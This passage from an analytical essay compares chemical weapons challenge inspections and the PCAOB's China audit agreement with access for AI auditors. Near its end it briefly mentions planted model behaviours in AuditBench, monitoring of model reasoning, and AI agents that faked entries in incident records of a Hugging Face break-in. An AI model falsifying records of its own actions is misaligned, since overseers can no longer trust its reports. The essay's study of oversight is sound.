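Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about the scope of their agreement within three weeks of announcing it, and no published term sets a deadline for settling such a dispute. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives inspectors and the inspected state a few days to settle the same kind of dispute.

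Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of any facility there, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, who can't be nationals of either state.

### The timetable of a challenge inspection

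Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the deadlines, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it in full in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The annex is as legally binding as the treaty's main articles, according to the same site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The table lists the deadline for each step at a site the state has not declared.

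| Hours after inspectors reach the point of entry | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The state has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | The state has given the inspectors access inside |

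If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the state's version becomes final. However, that version must contain the whole requested perimeter, and the state must still give access inside the requested perimeter by hour 108. The state can therefore gain time and keep the inspectors further out, but it can't exclude a building by changing the perimeter.

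The state can take up to five days to open the site after learning its location. While waiting at the perimeter, the inspectors can photograph traffic, take air and soil samples, and inspect departing vehicles. They can't search people or private cars leaving the site, so somebody could still carry out a folder of documents. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.

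### Managed access

The treaty requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", but lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The state and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see and do in each place. The treaty calls this managed access.

The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for the presence of listed chemicals or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

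The state may also use random selective access, under which it limits how many buildings the inspectors enter but the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If one building contains illegal production, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 60%. The method is therefore more likely to detect a large programme spread across several buildings than a small one confined to a single building.

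A state that refuses a request from inspectors must "make every reasonable effort" to answer their concern by other means. Suppose the inspectors suspect that a hangar where the state keeps a secret aircraft also contains a chemical plant. Their position is that they must enter, but their interest is to find out whether anyone makes chemical weapons inside. The state could cover the aircraft, let the inspectors look in from the doorway, and allow wipe samples that a laboratory tests only for the listed chemicals. If the cover is big enough to hide a reactor vessel, the state could lift part of it.

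"Every reasonable effort" is about as vague as "adequate access", and the state decides whether to lift a shroud. But the treaty requires a state that refuses to try to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. An AI developer under the same duty could withhold a diagram of its model's architecture only if it tried to answer the auditor's question by other means.

The inspectors must also report how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this allowed them to do their job. The state can ask the OPCW to leave confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons out of the report, and the OPCW decides. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI decided which non-public details to remove.

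These rules leave the state worse off if it doesn't reach a deal. Dragging out the talks over the perimeter gains it a few days at most, and refusing access altogether breaks the treaty. An innocent state has another reason to cooperate, because an inconclusive inspection leaves it under suspicion. A guilty state may prefer an inconclusive report, so the inspectors' account of how the state behaved is useful evidence.

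### Why nobody has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), published in July. The OPCW's own staff cannot start one. In an October statement (OPCW, 2025), the director-general reminded members that only they can act on allegations of chemical weapons use.

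States have instead asked the OPCW for missions designed for each case, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The OPCW says the treaty's drafters had a different political environment in mind. Another, simpler reason may be that a request is a public accusation. A government that makes one risks a retaliatory request against its own sites, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

Managed access therefore has no record in real challenge inspections, only in practice ones. In April 2025, 18 inspectors took a course in diplomatic negotiation, and in May, 13 inspectors rehearsed complex scenarios in Slovakia using live chemical agents. The OPCW's update lists the skills they practised, such as sampling and keeping track of evidence, but does not report how well managed access protected secrets or resolved suspicions. Even a good result would be limited evidence, since the host of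 an exercise has little reason to hide anything.

The update also lists practical obstacles. At the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not named the points of entry that inspectors should use, and 20 had not given complete information about visas. The deadlines for access are counted from when the inspectors arrive, so a visa problem could delay an inspection before any deadline starts to run.

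### Two laws and one set of papers

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read a firm's working papers, which record how the firm checked a company's accounts. The PCAOB does this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it couldn't in China.

Audit firms with Chinese clients could hardly obey both American and Chinese law. American law required them to open their audit papers to inspection. According to The Accountant, Chinese law required business records to stay in China, and its rules on state secrets and national security limited what foreigners could see.

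The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes the attempts to resolve this. China tightened its rules in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013, but WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* notes that it covered only papers for investigations of suspected violations, not regular inspections. A pilot inspection programme in 2016 soon ended in an impasse because the PCAOB thought China was allowing too little access.

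In December 2021, the PCAOB (2021) formally determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. It said the Chinese authorities would give access to audit papers only under a cooperative agreement, but repeatedly took positions that kept the two sides from finalising or fully carrying out such an agreement. Over 13 months, the 15 affected firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

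The two sides' interests conflicted less than these positions did. The PCAOB wanted to know whether investors could rely on the audits. China wanted to control sensitive data and prevent a foreign regulator from acting freely on its territory, but it also wanted its companies to raise money in New York. The talks failed for so long mainly because China was comfortable without a deal, since it could keep the audit papers closed while its companies remained on American exchanges.

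### How a deadline changed the talks

Congress changed that alternative with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. The Act required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in the companies concerned if the PCAOB reported for three years in a row that a foreign government was obstructing its inspections. The first bans could have come in 2024, and the Senate had passed a bill to bring them forward by a year.

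Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would lose 30 points by opening the papers and 100 if its companies lost their listings. Before the Act, China lost nothing by refusing. Afterwards, opening the papers was the better choice if China thought the chance of a ban was above 30%. The Act also made the threat credible because it required the SEC to carry it out, even though a ban would hurt American investors too.

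The parties could also remove the companies over which their interests really conflicted. In May 2022, YJ Fischer of the SEC suggested that China take companies that were "too sensitive to comply" off American exchanges, according to *US SEC official says issues with US-listed Chinese firms remain significant*. In the same speech, excerpted in *China-Based Companies* (2022), she called the claim that national security prevented firms from handing over audit papers "questionable at best". Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) notes that five state-owned companies moved to leave voluntarily shortly before the two sides reached a deal. If their departure halved the harm to China from opening the remaining papers, China would have had reason to open them at a 15% chance of a ban.

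The two sides signed the agreement on 26 August 2022. The Congressional Research Service thought the Act had probably prompted it, and the PCAOB credits the Act. The timing supports them, since nearly 20 years of talks without a deadline had produced much less. But the deadline also put pressure on the PCAOB, which had four months to send inspectors and reassess China by the end of the year.

### What the agreement gave each side

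According to the PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022), inspectors could choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and interview everyone involved in an audit. Neither side published the text of the agreement, reportedly at China's request, and the two sides described it differently. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) pointed out that they differed on who would choose the audits, and the Congressional Research Service listed other differences.

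| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides coordinate in advance |
| Papers | Complete and unredacted, though some sensitive data is "view only" | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | Direct access to all staff | Chinese officials take part |
| Place | Not mentioned | Inspectors work from Hong Kong |

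Some of these terms served both sides' interests. Under the "view only" procedure, the inspectors could read restricted data in full while China kept more control over copies. According to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*, the PCAOB could still keep what it needed. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that a Chinese official stressed the agreement's "equivalence", with each side able to inspect firms in the other's country. That made it easier for China to present the deal as cooperation between equals.

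The differing accounts may have helped both governments defend the deal at home, but they left open the hardest question, which was whether "coordinate in advance" let China steer inspectors away from certain audits. If it did, the access would not be complete. In a letter published by Senator Rick Scott's office, American lawmakers complained that the deal let China control access and withhold some kinds of information.

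### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB tested the agreement instead of arguing about its wording. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September 2022 (PCAOB, 2022). They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong.

The inspectors sought out the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits and added three as they learned more from the firms, including one prompted by something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. The eight audits were split evenly between the two firms. The inspectors reported that they received everything they asked for, on time and without redactions. The PCAOB also took testimony in separate investigations, from witnesses it had chosen itself. In December it withdrew its finding that China was obstructing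 it.

This was a good test because the inspectors asked for what China was most likely to refuse. An AI auditor could do the same by first requesting the kind of record a developer withheld last time. But the Congressional Research Service had noted in September that the first batch included no state-owned companies managed by the central government, which were presumably among the most sensitive.

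The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to a statement by the PCAOB's chair in The Accountant. A serious deficiency meant that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls, though the accounts could still be accurate. The PCAOB (2023) warned that the audits it reviews are not necessarily a representative sample, so the rate of seven in eight can't be applied to Chinese audits in general. Still, investors had relied on these audits for years while the PCAOB was unable to check for such problems.

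The PCAOB published the first reports in May 2023. That November it sanctioned three China-based firms and four individuals, with fines totalling $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. When it finds a weakness in a firm's quality controls, it makes the weakness public only if the firm fails to fix it within a year. A similar rule could work for an AI developer's slow-moving security procedures, but a year would be far too long for a dangerous fault in a model that people are already using.

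### Keeping the access open

The PCAOB's 2022 decision restarted the waiting period before a ban but left the threat of one in place, and Congress then shortened that period from three years to two. China would therefore still fare poorly without a deal, as long as the PCAOB is willing to report obstruction.

Doubts returned in 2026. In February, SEC Chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026).

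In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022 the inspectors worked from Hong Kong, so China appears to have relaxed at least one of its original conditions. But the visit is little help in judging whether inspectors can still choose any audit they like.

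### Where the comparison with AI fails

The first difference is legal backing. The OPCW's inspectors work under a treaty, and the PCAOB was backed by a statute that could end the American listings of about 200 Chinese companies. METR and Apollo rely mostly on contracts and public pledges. A developer that turns them away may face criticism, but it can still sell its model. The European Commission is in a much stronger position because it can impose penalties.

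Chemical plant and audit inspectors also have settled methods. The OPCW uses approved equipment and sends samples to laboratories that have passed proficiency tests, and the PCAOB inspected the Chinese firms the same way it inspects firms elsewhere. AI auditors have no methods as dependable. In the AuditBench experiments, an AI agent often missed the planted behaviour even with the best tool. A developer can therefore dispute both whether a test works and whether the auditor needs the access to run it. A clean result from an AI audit is also less reassuring than a clean laboratory sample.

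Managed access also assumes that a state can hide its secrets without hiding the evidence inspectors need. If the object under a shroud really is an aircraft, inspectors don't need to see it. In AI, the same information may be both secret and necessary as evidence. For example, a developer may want to keep a model's architecture secret, but the architecture determines whether monitoring the model's written reasoning can work.

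Finally, AI models change and are easy to copy. Inspectors can watch the exits of a chemical plant, and audit papers describe a financial year that is over. But a developer can update a model during an audit or run another copy elsewhere, and auditors have no physical exit to monitor. Incident records are the closest equivalent to audit papers, because they describe events that have already happened. But even in the records of the Hugging Face break-in, agents had faked some of the entries.
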